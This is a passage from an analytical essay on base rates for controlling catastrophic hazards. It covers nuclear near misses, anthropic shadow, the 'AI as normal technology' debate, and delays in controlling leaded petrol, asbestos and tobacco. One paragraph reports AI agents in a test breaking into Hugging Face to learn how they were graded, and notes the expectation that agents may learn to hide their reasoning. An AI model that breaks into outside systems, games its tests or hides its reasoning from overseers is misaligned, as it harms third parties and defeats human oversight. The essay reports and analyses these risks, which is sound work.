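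Nuclear weapons have spread more slowly than people feared. In March 1963 President Kennedy said there might be 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed nations by the 1970s, and today there are nine. Judged against that forecast, the effort to stop proliferation has gone well. Anyone compiling a base rate should look for forecasts of this kind.

The near misses are less reassuring. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen recalled that the president put the odds of war over Cuba in 1962 at between one in three and even. In 1979 American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training tape. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that the alarm was false. In 1995 Russian forces briefly mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile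 bases during a short conflict. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's summary *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the bases probably had nuclear roles, but both sides took steps to avoid escalation.

Each near miss is evidence that one safeguard failed and another held, but it is hard to turn that into a probability. A commenter in the online discussion *nuclear war anthropics* quotes the writer Julia Galef as saying she would have given many of the incidents a chance of "maybe 25%" of ending in war, "but it starts to add up". Five incidents at 25 per cent each would leave a 24 per cent chance of avoiding war in all of them, and ten would leave 6 per cent. Either the world has been very lucky or 25 per cent is too high for most of them. Galef took the combined risk as a reason to doubt her estimates, which seems right.

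By the end of 2026 much of the system of control was in poor shape:

- **Arsenals.** SIPRI estimates that the nine states had 12,187 warheads in January, with more than 2,100 on high alert. The long fall in the total is likely to reverse. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, put the number in military stockpiles at about 9,745, some 130 more than the estimate for a year earlier. China is expanding its arsenal fastest, and France has ordered an increase.
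- **Limits.** New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that President Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep respecting its main limits, and that no negotiations were under way.
- **Dialogue.** At Shenzhen in November the American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised to talk about reducing nuclear risks. The five oldest nuclear powers have had a formal dialogue since 2010, without tangible results, the Arms Control Association points out.
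- **Non-proliferation.** The NPT's review conference in May was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, proliferation and peaceful uses.
- **Testing.** The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has yet to enter into force, the Council on Foreign Relations notes. In late 2025 Trump ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, and Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, discussed whether this meant explosions or missile flights, which later official statements did not clear up.

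This case is still unresolved. The war people feared has not happened, so a compiler can't call it a failure, but several of the controls that would justify calling it a success have weakened or ended.

### What eighty quiet years prove

At a constant risk of 1 per cent a year, the probability of 80 quiet years is 0.99 to the power of 80, or about 45 per cent. The decades since 1945 therefore do not prove that the danger is small, though many people think they do.

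| Assumed risk per year | Probability of 80 quiet years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.5% | 67% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 2% | 20% |
| 5% | 2% |

The quiet years are strong evidence against a risk of 5 per cent a year. They are only weak evidence for a risk of 0.1 per cent over one of 1 per cent, because they are only about twice as likely under the lower figure. Those two risks have very different consequences over a century, but if the risk were 1 per cent a year, it would take about 300 years for the probability of an unbroken quiet record to fall to 5 per cent.

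How far the record should change someone's mind also depends on how sure they were beforehand. The blog essay *Datasets that change the odds you exist* (Dynomight, 2024) starts in 1962 with a 4 per cent yearly chance of a crisis like Cuba and a 25 per cent chance that such a crisis leads to war, so the yearly chance of war is 1 per cent. After 62 years without a war, someone who had thought that chance could be anywhere from zero to about 5 per cent should lower their estimate to about 0.64 per cent. Someone who had been almost certain of 1 per cent should lower it only to 0.986 per cent. Dynomight thinks nobody could be that certain about something as complicated as nuclear politics, and recommends the first, modest reduction.

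The danger of nuclear war is concentrated in a few crises, and the same few governments have been in the same kind of stand-off throughout, so the years without a war are not separate trials. If every quiet year did count as a trial, the Jeffreys method would give a risk of 0.5/81, or 0.6 per cent a year. If the trials were ten serious crises, it would give 0.5/11, or 4.5 per cent per crisis. Nobody knows how many crises there were, since governments keep some of them secret. For a base rate of hazards, the whole period is one unfinished trial, and counting it as 80 successes would far outweigh every other case on the list.

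### Failures that leave nobody to record them

Some people object that the quiet years prove even less than this, because a war that killed everyone would have left nobody to notice it. *Anthropic shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom 2010) makes the same argument about natural disasters. People estimate the risk of asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes from how often they happened in the past, and the paper argues that these estimates are systematically too low because nobody would be alive to make one after a disaster that killed everyone. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom 2005) had already raised the problem for disasters that could destroy the planet, and proposed a way around it.

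An earlier paper by one of the three, Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, sets out the idea in a simple model. Call the chance of a catastrophe in some period *P* and the chance that humanity survives one *Q*. Among histories that still have people in them, the share that contain a catastrophe is *PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*). With *P* at 0.5 and *Q* at 0.1, imagine 1,000 planets:

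1. A catastrophe strikes 500 of them and misses the other 500.
2. Of the 500 it strikes, 50 keep their people.
3. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, and 50 of these, or 9 per cent, have a catastrophe in their past.

The true risk was 50 per cent, 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero, and Ćirković concludes that the record is useless for events nobody could survive.

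Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but thinks it answers the wrong question. The model starts with a known risk and works out what survivors will find in their past, whereas someone estimating a risk has to infer it from a known past. Suppose geologists find ten eruptions in 110 periods, and each had a 10 per cent chance of sparing humanity. The chance of living through ten such eruptions is one in ten billion, however common eruptions are, so survival doesn't favour a high risk over a low one. The estimate therefore depends only on the count, and ten eruptions in 110 periods are more than a billion billion times as likely if the risk of an eruption is one in 11 per period than if it is one half.

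Thomas argues that two effects cancel out. Survivors tend to find fewer eruptions than the true risk would suggest, but their survival is itself evidence that the risk is low. Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history from a planet that was never in danger. Unlike us, the Martian could have discovered that humanity had died out, but we both have the same evidence about eruptions and should reach the same estimate.

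Thomas explains why this need not be ordinary survivorship bias, despite the resemblance. If a researcher seeks out centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, their long lives prove little about the diet, because the researcher would have found some centenarians anyway. If the researcher had picked the same people at random when they were young, their reaching 100 would be good evidence that the diet helps. Jack, the survivor in the supervolcano model, is not exactly like either group, so we need the calculation, not just an analogy, to settle the question.

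Two blog essays use Russian roulette to reach the same answer. In *against anthropic shadow*, a player might have picked up a safer or a more dangerous gun. A player who survives should think it more likely that the gun was the safer one. If the safer gun had one bullet in six chambers and the other had five, the odds that the player has the safer one rise from even to five to one. Dynomight adds that the player learns nothing from surviving if every gun is known to have the same number of bullets. How much the player learns depends on how unsure they were about the gun beforehand, and would be the same if losers went home instead of dying.

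The replies don't end the dispute. Thomas expects disagreement about how to reason when the number of people who ever live depends on the event in question. *against anthropic shadow* takes a firm position only on a case with a single world. *nuclear fine tuning* extends the selection argument to nuclear war and to any past threat that would have left far fewer people alive. The extension is weaker than the original argument because a war that spared a large part of humanity would have left plenty of people to record it.

 

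Thomas's reply means that someone compiling a base rate can treat survival as ordinary evidence. Eighty years without nuclear war are only weak evidence of safety because the period is short and the crises were few, and they would be equally weak evidence for a Martian. The selection effect still matters for the candidate pool, because we would find no human extinctions in the record whether the world had been safe or merely lucky.

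### Where to put the bar

A high threshold keeps the hazards that most resemble the worst fears about AI, but there are few of them. If half the hazards end well, chance alone can move the rate by about 31 percentage points either way with ten cases, and by about 10 points with 100. Lowering the threshold makes the rate steadier but adds hazards of a different kind. Suppose people control 80 per cent of 90 small hazards and 40 per cent of ten large ones. The combined rate is 76 per cent, which is close to the rate for small hazards but nearly double the rate for large ones.

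The test of success sets a lower limit on severity. A hazard too small to fail the test of timely control would pass however badly people managed it, so including it would inflate the success rate, as including a false alarm would. The lowest sensible threshold for timely control is therefore a prospective severity of about a million deaths or irreversible global damage.

The compiler can then raise the threshold to ten million deaths, and then to the deaths of a tenth of humanity, and publish the success rate and the number of cases at each level. At a tenth of humanity, the list shrinks to nuclear war, engineered pathogens and perhaps climate change under the worst forecasts. All of these are unresolved, so there is no success rate to calculate.

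## Setting a threshold for novelty

Some hazards severe enough for the list were familiar long before anyone tried to control them. Many people worry about AI because they think nothing like it has existed before, so a compiler might want to include only past hazards that were new in their day. But a hazard can be new in one sense and old in another. Novelty can mean:

- **A new technology.** Nobody had used anything like it before.
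- **A new way of causing harm.** Nobody had seen or foreseen how it would injure people or the planet.
- **A danger that experience can't measure.** Nobody could use earlier cases to estimate how likely or how large the harm would be.

Leaded fuel was hardly new in any of these senses. People had known since antiquity that lead was poisonous, and the refiners who added it to petrol in the 1920s were using an old material on a new scale. They did not know from experience what small daily doses would do to whole cities, but they could have known much else about the danger. Asbestos is similar. People wove it into cloth in ancient times, and when industry began using it in bulk in the nineteenth century, doctors already knew that dust could ruin workers' lungs. The unfamiliar harm was the cancers that appear decades later.

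CFCs were an ordinary product that caused a new kind of harm. Manufacturers chose them because older refrigerator gases could poison people or catch fire. The stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also let them drift unchanged up to the ozone layer, which they damaged. A compiler who looked only at the technology would miss the new harm, which made the case hard.

Nuclear weapons were a new technology and caused harm in a new way. They were only partly new in the third sense, because physicists could calculate some of the risks, including whether the first test would ignite the atmosphere, but not whether governments would use the weapons.

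### The argument that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against treating AI as unprecedented in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool and that people can keep control of it without drastic new policies or technical breakthroughs, not that it is minor or harmless.

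Their main reason is that AI does good or harm when people use it, and general-purpose technologies take decades to come into wide use. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners redesigned them. Regulators, employers and customers therefore have many chances to step in.

Narayanan and Kapoor also appeal to the history of industrial safety. Companies running steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants, garment factories and early airlines competed by neglecting safety, since workers and customers bore most of the consequences of accidents. That competition ended when regulators made the companies bear them. For accidents with civilian AI, they prefer a comparison with nuclear power to one with nuclear weapons, because the harm from a badly run reactor falls mostly on the country that runs it. They leave military AI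 out of their argument, and they admit that regulators have been slow to deal with social media, where it is hard to trace a harm to a product.

Like Crawford's stories of electrical fires and smog, these industries don't show how often regulation arrives in time, which weakens them as evidence for a base rate.

Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that an AI system would cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims its developers never intended. They argue that a robot that stole paperclips when asked to get them quickly would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones. They also expect that AI will never be meaningfully more capable than people using it, so auditing, monitoring and limits on what a system can access should be enough to control it.

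### The argument that superintelligence differs in kind

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that AI far smarter than any human would probably kill everyone, but they don't distrust technology in general. On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Are you just pessimistic?*, they say they are more enthusiastic than most people about nuclear power, genetic engineering and new medicines, and somewhat less worried about nuclear war and the worst climate scenarios. They fear superintelligence in particular because "other technologies don't think for themselves", or plot ways to escape, or build still more powerful technologies.

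Yudkowsky and Soares are not pessimistic about managing hazards in general, so a good record with other hazards is roughly what they would expect. Successes such as the ozone treaty therefore do little to refute them.

The most detailed reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), which Scott Alexander co-wrote. The group forecasts that within two to ten years AI will begin improving itself, in a loop that ends with systems far beyond human ability. If that happens, the slow adoption of electricity is a poor guide, because the first important users would be the AI companies themselves, which have few regulators to satisfy and know their own products well.

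The group agrees that familiar precautions are useful while AI is close to human level, but doubts that they would hold against something much cleverer. An email filter stops an ordinary fraudster but not a determined national intelligence service, which is why spy agencies take care that their own staff are loyal. The group also sees no reason why ability should stop near the human level. It compares assuming such a limit to concluding that nothing can go faster than 25 miles an hour because that is the fastest runner's top speed.

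The comparison with spies suggests that an opponent who plans is less new than Yudkowsky and Soares imply. The companies that sold asbestos looked for ways round bans, and governments in nuclear crises have tried to outwit each other. A hazard that does the planning itself, without needing people to defend it, would be new.

### The exchange since 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor answered their critics in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They thought Alexander's reply mostly failed to address their argument. They said self-improvement matters little to their case because the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie largely outside the software, where a better design can't remove them. But they acknowledged in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI learned to improve itself.

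They also denied that they were sorting technologies into "normal" and "abnormal". They claimed only that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, a claim they called very weak and, for many readers, almost a tautology. This makes their work hard to use as an inclusion criterion, because they don't specify which past technologies to leave out.

A year later, an incident led to a larger revision. During a test, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the test was graded. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) conceded that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is still developing and testing a system, had been too confident that companies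 would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how fast AI could improve in fields such as hacking.

The point about testing weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity, which hurt people in the homes and factories that used it. These agents did damage before anyone could intervene at the stage where the pair had expected most of the danger. But they think the incidents support another of their claims, that dangerous behaviour becomes visible while it is still fairly harmless. The agents were poor at hiding their tracks, and the public reaction was fierce. That is a fair reading of events so far, but many safety researchers expect agents to learn to conceal their reasoning, and if agents do, future warnings may not come so early.

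Narayanan was still defending the comparison in October. The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026) introduces his position as the view that AI resembles past revolutionary technologies closely enough that "we have a road map to deal with it". In November, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) described people as adopting generative AI in the most normal way imaginable. Even if that is right, it establishes only how people adopt the technology, not whether its hazards are familiar, since people also bought refrigerators containing CFCs in a normal way.

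### Dangers that nobody can estimate

The two camps are closer to agreement on whether past cases can be used to estimate the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor write, in a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, that AI risk has "no useful reference class" and no precise model. They therefore reject numerical estimates of it, so citing their essay in support of a comforting base rate goes beyond what they argue.

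They doubt what they call catastrophic misalignment and class it as a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that research could settle the question. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the uncertainty. They don't consider nuclear war speculative, because its likelihood depends on how the future unfolds.

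The AI Futures Project objects that the difference is only one of degree. Two groups of skilled forecasters have disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. The Project also fears that officials will ignore a risk once someone has labelled it speculative. It recalls that in March 2020 some people dismissed a COVID pandemic as unlikely because most alarming scenarios never happen. It admits that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, proved unfounded.

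A list of past hazards should include those that began as speculative, because that label is least useful early on, when it would matter most. In 1974 ozone depletion by CFCs was a speculative risk, because chemists had described how it might happen but nobody had measured any loss. Recombinant DNA was also a speculative risk that year. The danger from CFCs proved real, and the danger from recombinant DNA probably didn't. Leaving out every hazard that began as speculative would remove some of the best evidence about how people act on early warnings.

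### Tests that depend on the outcome

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, takes a position between the camps. Masoud Makrehchi, an engineer at Ontario Tech University, compares AI with nuclear technology for its risks, with the Industrial Revolution for its effects on work, and with earlier computing for the way it spreads. He proposes five tests of whether it is still following the usual pattern:

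1. Simple trends continue to predict how well new systems perform.
2. AI systems don't materially improve themselves without human oversight.
3. Audits and incident reports reduce harm faster than it grows.
4. Computing power, energy and data still limit progress.
5. Labour markets, schools and laws adapt within years, before events overwhelm them.

These are sensible things to watch as AI develops, but the tests on audits and adaptation would be dangerous as inclusion criteria. A technology counts as normal under these tests if institutions cope with it, so using them to choose cases would again select on the outcome.

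Makrehchi also argues that history has no example of a true break, only rapid changes that societies eventually absorbed. His closest candidates include the Black Death, nuclear weapons and the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492. Governments and markets survived the Columbian Exchange, but the diseases killed most of the people then living in the Americas. His claim is about eventual control, and several of his examples would badly fail a test of timely control.

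### What a novelty bar does to the list

Of the seven standard cases, only nuclear weapons meet a strict threshold for novelty. They were plainly new both as a technology and in the way they caused harm, and that case is still unresolved. No case qualifies if the threshold also requires a danger that nobody could estimate at all, or a technology that thinks for itself.

A loose novelty threshold would include too many technologies, such as toasters, which were once new, and many bridges, whose designs are new. The severity threshold should already have excluded these, so the novelty threshold does not need to.

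The larger risk is that people appeal to novelty whenever a past case is unwelcome. An optimist can exclude tobacco because people had smoked it for centuries, and a pessimist can exclude ozone depletion because a gas can't resist efforts to control it. Guessing at motives doesn't help much, because wanting a claim to be true doesn't make it false. For example, *ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and the critique's author admits to wanting that too.

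A better check is to ask anyone who appeals to novelty to name the new feature, explain how it changes the chance of control, and then apply it to every case on the list. Yudkowsky and Soares pass this check because they name features that none of the seven hazards has, so their objection excludes the failures as well as the successes. But this also means that no past record can support their conclusion, which has to rest on their arguments about superintelligence alone.

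### Scoring novelty by degree

A graded score keeps more of the evidence than a yes-or-no rule. The compiler gives each hazard 0 (familiar), 1 (partly new) or 2 (new) for each meaning of novelty. The compiler scores the technology and the way it causes harm using only what people knew when the technology came into wide use, and scores estimation using only what they could work out at the first credible warning.

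| Hazard | Technology | Way of causing harm | Estimation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded fuel | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Tobacco | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Asbestos | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Ozone depletion | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Climate change | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Nuclear weapons | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Recombinant DNA | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

These scores are judgements, and another compiler could easily differ by a point. Tobacco gets 1 for technology because smoking was an old habit but machines had begun to mass-produce cigarettes. It gets 0 for estimation because by 1950 researchers could compare smokers' cancer rates with those of other people. Climate change gets 1 for estimation because physicists could estimate the warming much better than anyone could estimate the damage. Recombinant DNA gets 1 for how it causes harm, since people knew epidemics well, but 2 for estimation because biologists had neither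 data nor a theory.

Leaded fuel, tobacco and asbestos, the hazards that pessimists cite most often, have the three lowest totals. A novelty threshold would exclude them first, so it favours the optimists here, even though pessimists are usually the ones who argue from novelty. This pattern may exist because familiar products already had large industries and loyal customers to defend them when the evidence of harm arrived. With so few cases, it could also be chance.

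The threshold has a large effect on the success rate. The rough tally is two successes in six cases, or 33 per cent. This leaves out recombinant DNA as a probable false alarm, and counts nuclear weapons as a success so far and climate change as a failure. A threshold of 4 points keeps only ozone depletion, climate change and nuclear weapons, which raises the rate to 67 per cent. Keeping all six cases and weighting each by its total points gives the successes 9 points out of 20, or 45 per cent.

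The weighted rate is also less sensitive to small changes in scoring. If asbestos gets one more point, it passes the threshold and the rate under the yes-or-no rule falls from 67 to 50 per cent, while the weighted rate falls only from 45 to 43 per cent. The weights are still arbitrary, because nothing proves that a hazard with 4 points is twice as informative as one with 2, so the compiler should publish the unweighted rate as well.

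On the same scale, Narayanan and Kapoor's position probably puts AI at about 4, with 1 for the technology, 1 for the way it causes harm and 2 for estimation. Yudkowsky and Soares would give it 6, higher than any of the seven past hazards.

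## Setting a threshold for speed

A technology's speed can mean how quickly people take it up, how soon it makes them ill or how promptly governments act, so anyone compiling a base rate has to time each of these separately. The distinction matters because even someone who thinks AI is much like older technologies may say that it moves too fast for their history to be a guide. Leaded fuel, asbestos and tobacco did their damage over generations, whereas AI companies release new models every few months.

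### Three clocks

- **Spread time** is how long a technology takes to reach enough people, or enough of the planet, to cause mass harm.
- **Latency** is the delay between exposure and the harm that follows.
- **Response time** is how long institutions take to get from the first credible warning to effective control.

Spread time and latency determine the response window, the time between the first credible warning and the point after which nobody can prevent mass harm. Control is timely only if the response time is shorter than this window.

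A long latency often gives institutions less time to act. Suppose a product gains a million new users a year and kills a tenth of them 30 years after they first use it, whether or not they stop.

1. After 10 years, ten million people have used it. A million deaths are now unavoidable, though nobody has died.
2. After 30 years, the first users die. If their deaths are the first warning, it comes 20 years after the window closed.
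3. After 40 years, the death toll reaches a million. By then 40 million people have used the product, and four million of them will die of it.

If a chemist had worked out the danger in year 2, institutions would have had eight years to act, but only three if the product had gained two million users a year.

Real hazards are more complicated than the example. Smokers who quit avoid much of the risk, so tobacco deaths become unavoidable more slowly. Lead from exhaust fumes stays in the soil, so some exposure continues after sales of leaded petrol end.

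### Leaded petrol, 1922 to 2021

In the early 1920s General Motors (GM) wanted a fuel additive to stop its new engines from knocking. Its chief chemist, Thomas Midgley, who later developed CFCs, chose tetraethyl lead. In 1922, before leaded petrol went on sale, a chemistry professor named Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust on busy streets would be a "serious menace to the public health". When the Surgeon General asked GM about the danger, Midgley replied that the company had considered it very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken" (Needleman and Gee, *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*).

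In October 1924 lead poisoning killed five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey and caused severe symptoms in another 35. New York banned sales of leaded petrol. The following May the Surgeon General called a conference in Washington, which lasted less than seven hours. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted there that lead poisoning would come on so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. Frank Howard represented the Ethyl Corporation, which GM and its partners had set up to make the lead additive. He called the additive an "apparent gift of God".

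Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. The committee spent seven months studying 252 garage attendants, drivers and factory workers, and found no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease. It urged the government to pay for long-term studies, but the government never did. For the next 40 years Ethyl and GM paid for all the research on the additive.

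In the 1960s and 1970s, scientists outside the industry showed that people carried hundreds of times more lead than before the Industrial Revolution, levels the industry had called normal. Japan was the first country to regulate the additive, according to the Oxford Lead Symposium. In the 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered a gradual reduction, partly because lead ruins the platinum in catalytic converters. It added health grounds in case someone invented a converter without platinum. Industry challenged the rules all the way to the Supreme Court and lost. Annual surveys from 1976 found American blood lead levels falling along with lead in petrol, according to *Lead in petrol* (1990), a review in a journal of the World Health Organization (WHO).

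European countries completed their phase-out between 1998 and 2005, but in 2002 leaded petrol was still on sale in 117 countries. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and its partners then offered governments technical help, invested in refinery upgrades and dealt with resistance from local oil dealers and lead producers, according to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). Sub-Saharan Africa had stopped selling it by 2006. Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline* reported that Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, meant to continue until the end of 2021, but its stocks ran out in July.

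The last sale came 99 years after Clark's warning. UNEP estimates that the ban prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. By most estimates, lead from all sources, including old paint, batteries and polluted soil, still kills more than a million people a year. These estimates don't separate out deaths from the lead that petrol left behind. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

### Asbestos since 1898

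Large-scale mining of asbestos began in Canada in 1879. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that the dust had injured workers' lungs and that its particles looked sharp and glass-like under a microscope. According to Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, a London doctor told a government inquiry in 1906 about a patient who said he was the last survivor of ten people in his workroom, but nobody checked the story. That year a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile mills. By 1918 American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

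Strong evidence on lung scarring from asbestos came in 1930, when two British officials published a study of 363 workers. A quarter had the disease, including 66 per cent of those with at least 20 years in the job. Gerald Bellhouse, the chief inspector, wrote in the Factory Department's *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs* that fitting extraction fans posed no serious difficulties outside the textile mills. Britain introduced the world's first controls on asbestos dust in 1931, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and the authorities brought just two prosecutions before 1969.

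The link between asbestos and cancer took longer to establish. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that workers exposed to asbestos for 20 years or more had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. Turner Brothers, the company that had asked for the study, tried to suppress it. Five years later researchers in South Africa published 47 cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, and found that all but two of the patients had been near asbestos. For some, the only contact had been playing on waste dumps as children. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma.

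Iceland was the first country to ban all uses of asbestos, in 1983, according to IISD's *Asbestos*. France followed in 1997 and Britain in 1999. In the United States, the EPA issued a ban in 1989, but a court struck most of it down in 1991. EPA's *Biden-Harris Administration finalizes ban on ongoing uses of asbestos* (2024) announced a new rule against chrysotile, or white asbestos, the only type the country still imported. In 2025 the agency said it would review the rule but dropped that plan three weeks later, as E&E News' *EPA upholds Biden-era asbestos ban* reported.

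On 19 November 2026 the same appeals court that struck down the 1989 ban dismissed every challenge to the new one. Chemical companies' associations thought the rule was too strict, while a union and several health groups thought it was too weak. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, Judge Engelhardt (2026) ruled that none of them had properly shown that the rule harmed them or their members. He did not decide whether the rule was lawful, and noted that other judges on his court had recently overturned a similar EPA rule. Gelman (2026), a workers' compensation lawyer, adds in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* that asbestos already in buildings remains unregulated.

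The ban is also gradual. Chlorine plants have until 2036 to stop using asbestos, and gaskets for nuclear waste disposal can contain it until the end of 2037, according to Flanagan's *Asbestos* (2026), the US Geological Survey's annual summary. Flanagan estimates that mines worldwide produced 960,000 tonnes in 2025 and that consumption has fallen by more than half since 2000. Production may be higher, because *A Peek behind Russia's Asbestos Curtain* (2026), by IBAS, a group that campaigns for a worldwide ban, cites newer data that put Russian output at its usual level.

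More than 50 countries have banned asbestos, but workplace exposure alone still kills over 200,000 people a year, according to WHO's *Asbestos* (2024), which uses estimates for 2016. The count from Deane's report is therefore 128 years so far.

Bartrip, in *Too little too late*, thinks that starting the count in the 1890s relies on hindsight, because there were only isolated references to the danger and no compelling evidence until the late 1920s. Bartrip is right that we shouldn't assume officials in 1900 knew what we know. But Deane was a competent observer who reported injured lungs and jagged dust, which is enough for a first credible warning. Even if the count started in 1930, the delay would be 96 years.

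### Tobacco since 1939

Millions of people already smoked when evidence linking cigarettes to lung cancer appeared. In 1939 a German doctor, Franz Hermann Müller, found many more heavy smokers among lung cancer patients than among healthy men. Larger British and American studies confirmed the link in 1950.

In January 1954 American cigarette companies published a statement in hundreds of newspapers. They said they believed their products did not injure health and promised to pay for research. Ten years later the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Britain banned cigarette advertising on television in 1965, and the United States required a health warning on packets from 1966. In 2006 an American federal judge ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public.

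Governments adopted a tobacco control treaty in 2003, and it took effect in 2005. According to WHO's *Tobacco and nicotine* (2026), it now has 183 parties and covers more than 90 per cent of the world's people. But only 41 countries, with 12 per cent of the world's population, tax tobacco as heavily as WHO recommends. Sixty-eight ban all tobacco advertising and sponsorship, and 79 have comprehensive smoke-free laws. About 1.2 billion people still use tobacco, and it kills more than seven million people a year, including 1.6 million non-smokers exposed to second-hand smoke.

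Medical Xpress (2017) reported that yearly deaths from tobacco had risen from four million at the turn of the century to seven million, and that WHO expected more than a billion this century. Those figures reflect how people smoked decades ago, so they may make current controls look worse than they are. Tobacco controls reached 4.7 billion people in 2017, according to DW's *WHO* (2017), and now reach over six billion. Even so, it is hard to call tobacco controlled when it still kills millions of people a year, 87 years after Müller's study.

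### What the delays have in common

| | Leaded petrol | Asbestos | Tobacco |
|---|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | 1922 | 1898 | 1939 |
| Decisive evidence | 1960s and 1970s | 1930 for lung scarring; 1955 to 1964 for cancers | 1950 |
| First national limits | 1970s | 1931 | Mid-1960s |
| Wide control | 2021 | Not yet | Not yet |
| Years from warning to first limits | About 50 | 33 | About 26 |
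| Years from warning to wide control | 99 | 128 so far | 87 so far |
| Deaths a year now | Over 1 million from all lead; petrol's share unclear | Over 200,000 from exposure at work | Over 7 million |

Two of the three delays are unfinished, so a compiler has to record them as minimums. The finished case alone gives 99 years. Including the other two as if they had ended in 2026 gives an average of about 105, which can only rise. Dropping unfinished cases makes institutions look faster than they are, because the slowest responses are the most likely to be unfinished.

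The first limits often came soon after the decisive evidence. Britain acted on asbestos dust within a year of the 1930 study, and governments began cutting lead in petrol around the time independent scientists showed how much of it people were absorbing. Most of the delay came earlier, while the evidence was missing, or later, while weak limits stayed in place or other countries did nothing.

### Why the evidence was late

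Companies did a lot to keep evidence from appearing. GM paid the US Bureau of Mines to test leaded petrol on animals, but Ethyl's conditions let it approve draft reports and required the word "ethyl" in place of "lead", even in internal letters. Henderson refused to take part in the study and soon lost his contracts with the bureau and Standard Oil. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Ethyl's competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol, on the ground that it was entirely safe.

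The industry's leading expert, Robert Kehoe, also made an error that happened to suit his employers. He compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same plant, found lead in both groups and concluded that the lead was natural. When critics objected, he went to a farming village in Mexico and found lead there too, in the food and utensils as well as in the people. He took this as proof that some lead was normal.

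Latency gave companies an argument that opponents could not answer at the time. Asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear, so proof of harm always came from the dustier factories of the past, and managers could say that conditions had improved. It would take another few decades to show whether the new conditions were safe, and by then the factories had changed again. Gee and Greenberg call this gap the "latency lacuna". They also report that when Gee visited asbestos plants in the 1980s, workers pointed to the healthy pensioners who came to the annual party. This is survivorship bias again, because the workers who had died were not counted.

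The spread of smoking, another slow hazard, made it harder to prove that asbestos had caused any particular lung cancer. Asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by about five, smoking alone by about ten, and the two together by more than 50.

### Why control was late even with evidence

Once there was good evidence of harm, the main obstacle to action was that the people who profited from the product did not pay for the damage. Turner Brothers made almost £9 million in 1965, while workers' families, hospitals and the owners of buildings bore most of the cost of asbestos. A lack of alternatives was rarely the obstacle. Midgley himself drove to an engineers' meeting in 1921 on petrol containing 30 per cent alcohol and praised the blend, though it was expensive. American oil refineries were using mineral wool instead of asbestos in the 1940s.

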